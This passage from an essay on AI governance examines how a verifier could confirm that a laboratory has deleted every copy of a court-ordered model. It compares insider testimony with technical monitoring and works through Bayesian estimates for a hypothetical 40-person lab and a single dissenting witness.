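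Rotblat gave human reporting a larger role. He thought technology could already verify reductions to a few per cent of existing nuclear arsenals, but for complete elimination he called citizen reporting "the necessary supplement to technological verification". He was confident in it partly because a nuclear weapons programme needs many specialists.

Baker and colleagues argue that each of their six layers, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so verification could still succeed if one layer failed. The personnel-based layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, while the technical layers could probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. The layers also protect one another. For example, employees may notice when someone tampers with a monitoring device.

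Portnoy's arrangement does not work for a deletion order because no instrument can provide the main assurance about dormant copies. Rotblat was right that a standard of zero requires help from people, but one person can keep a copy of the weights without involving the specialists Rotblat was counting on. Baker and colleagues' argument is persuasive for large-scale training, but the layers that still work against a dormant copy mostly depend on the same few people.

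Supporters of relying on people now can argue that a dangerous model may have to be shut down before better instruments exist. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026), an updated account of Scher and Thiergart's work, still warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced governments. A court can start interviews the week it issues an order. Inspectors with physical access can also make up for missing technology by, for example, counting chips and installing cameras, and employees can tell them where to look. Supporters can also point out that no improvement in chips will ever detect a dormant copy on an unplugged drive.

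The main argument against relying on insider reports is that whoever keeps a copy of the AI also chooses who knows about it, and may control what those people have to fear. A power meter that nobody has tampered with gives the same reading whether the staff are loyal, frightened or indifferent. Engineers can also measure how often an instrument fails by paying a team to try to fool it, but no similar test can show how often employees fail to report a real copy. A government that relies on their reports may therefore accept a risk of unknown size, and could sign a treaty it would have rejected had it known how large the risk was.

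The case for relying on testimony seems stronger for training runs than for dormant copies, at least where staff can resign and speak safely. Many people witness a training run, and instruments can replace testimony as they improve. For dormant copies, the critics are right that testimony is unreliable, but they offer nothing better. The verifier should use what people say but refuse to certify that no copy exists. It can reduce the risk more by limiting access to the weights before an order than by questioning people afterwards.

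### A laboratory with 40 people

In a hypothetical case, a court orders a laboratory to delete a model whose weights 40 people have had permission to read. The laboratory declares that ten drives hold copies. Inspectors confirm that the service is off and that the known chips are no longer training the model. They test all ten drives and shred them. They also interview the 40 people separately, and the accounts agree on the important points. A year later, nobody has reported a hidden copy.

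Suppose the verifier began with a 10 per cent estimate that a hidden copy existed, made up of a 6 per cent chance that one person had kept a copy alone, a 3 per cent chance that three people knew about one, and a 1 per cent chance that ten people had helped to keep one on a manager's orders.

Suppose also that a lone liar has a 90 per cent chance of getting through the interviews without a contradiction, while a group of ten has a 30 per cent chance. Each person who knows about a copy then has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it during the year. That chance is lower than in earlier examples because someone who has just lied to an interviewer is unlikely to confess soon afterwards. If there is no copy, the interviews still have a 5 per cent chance of producing a contradiction, and there is a 2 per cent chance of a false report.

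To update each estimate, the verifier multiplies it by the chance of consistent interviews and the chance of no report, and then divides by the total for all four possibilities:

| Possibility | Estimate before | Chance of consistent interviews | Chance of no report | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden copy | 90% | 95% | 98% | 91.8% |
| One person kept a copy | 6% | 90% | 98% | 5.8% |
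| Three people know of a copy | 3% | 70% | 94% | 2.2% |
| Ten people know of a copy | 1% | 30% | 82% | 0.3% |

The chance of a hidden copy has fallen only from 10 to about 8 per cent. The evidence makes a large conspiracy much less likely but barely changes the chance that one person acted alone. The calculation leaves out the ten shredded drives because the laboratory would have handed them over whether or not a copy was hidden.

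The verifier could defend a finding that the laboratory has stopped the service and the training, and destroyed every copy it declared. The finding could add that there is no sign of an undeclared copy and that a large group is unlikely to be hiding one. It could not say that the laboratory has deleted every copy of the model, because one or a few people may have kept one, a risk the verifier roughly estimates at 8 per cent.

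The estimate depends heavily on the starting figure, so the verifier should publish that figure too. With the same proportions, a starting figure of 2 per cent would have led to a final estimate of about 1.6 per cent.

Whether an 8 per cent risk is acceptable is a matter of judgment, not a technical question. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Washington and Moscow disagreed about how many inspections were needed, and each government's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. They signed a treaty that left out underground tests. A court can similarly decide that 8 per cent is tolerable for an outdated model but too high for one that could help someone make a biological weapon. In the second case, it might keep the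 laboratory under supervision for longer.

An outside log would have helped more than the interviews did. Suppose another firm had kept a log of copies since the laboratory first saved the weights, and inspectors could account for every entry. If a hidden copy had a 40 per cent chance of escaping the log, and an honest laboratory had a 90 per cent chance of producing a log with no unexplained entries, the estimated chance of a hidden copy would fall from about 8 to about 4 per cent.

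### One witness disagrees

Suppose no outside log was kept, and after a year one of the 40 engineers changes her account. She says that in March, before the court issued its order, she saw a colleague connect a drive to a storage server and copy the weights. She gives the date and describes the drive. Building records confirm that she and the colleague were both there that day.

The other 39 people may have told the truth when they said they knew of no hidden copy. Only those who were in the room that day could contradict the witness who reported the copying, so the verifier should not treat the case as 39 against one. The ten erased drives do not contradict her either, unless one of them is the drive she saw. The copying was probably lawful in March, and the laboratory may have declared and destroyed that drive later. Inspectors should therefore compare her description of the drive with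 their list of serial numbers before they accuse anyone.

If the drive is not on the list, her report is strong evidence of a hidden copy. Suppose a report this detailed and well supported would come from 2 per cent of laboratories with a hidden copy and 0.1 per cent of those without one. Its likelihood ratio is then 20, and the estimated probability of a hidden copy rises from about 8 to about 64 per cent.

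The verifier should then withdraw its finding about undeclared copies but keep its findings about the service, the training and the ten drives. It should ask the court for a search of the colleague's office, home and online accounts before he learns of the report. If inspectors find the drive and the hashes match, the claim that no undeclared copy existed is false, even if everyone else has sworn to it. If they find nothing, and such a search would have found the drive half the time, the estimate is still about 47 per cent. The verifier should then keep the case open, question the colleague about that day and consider offering him immunity for handing over every copy he has.
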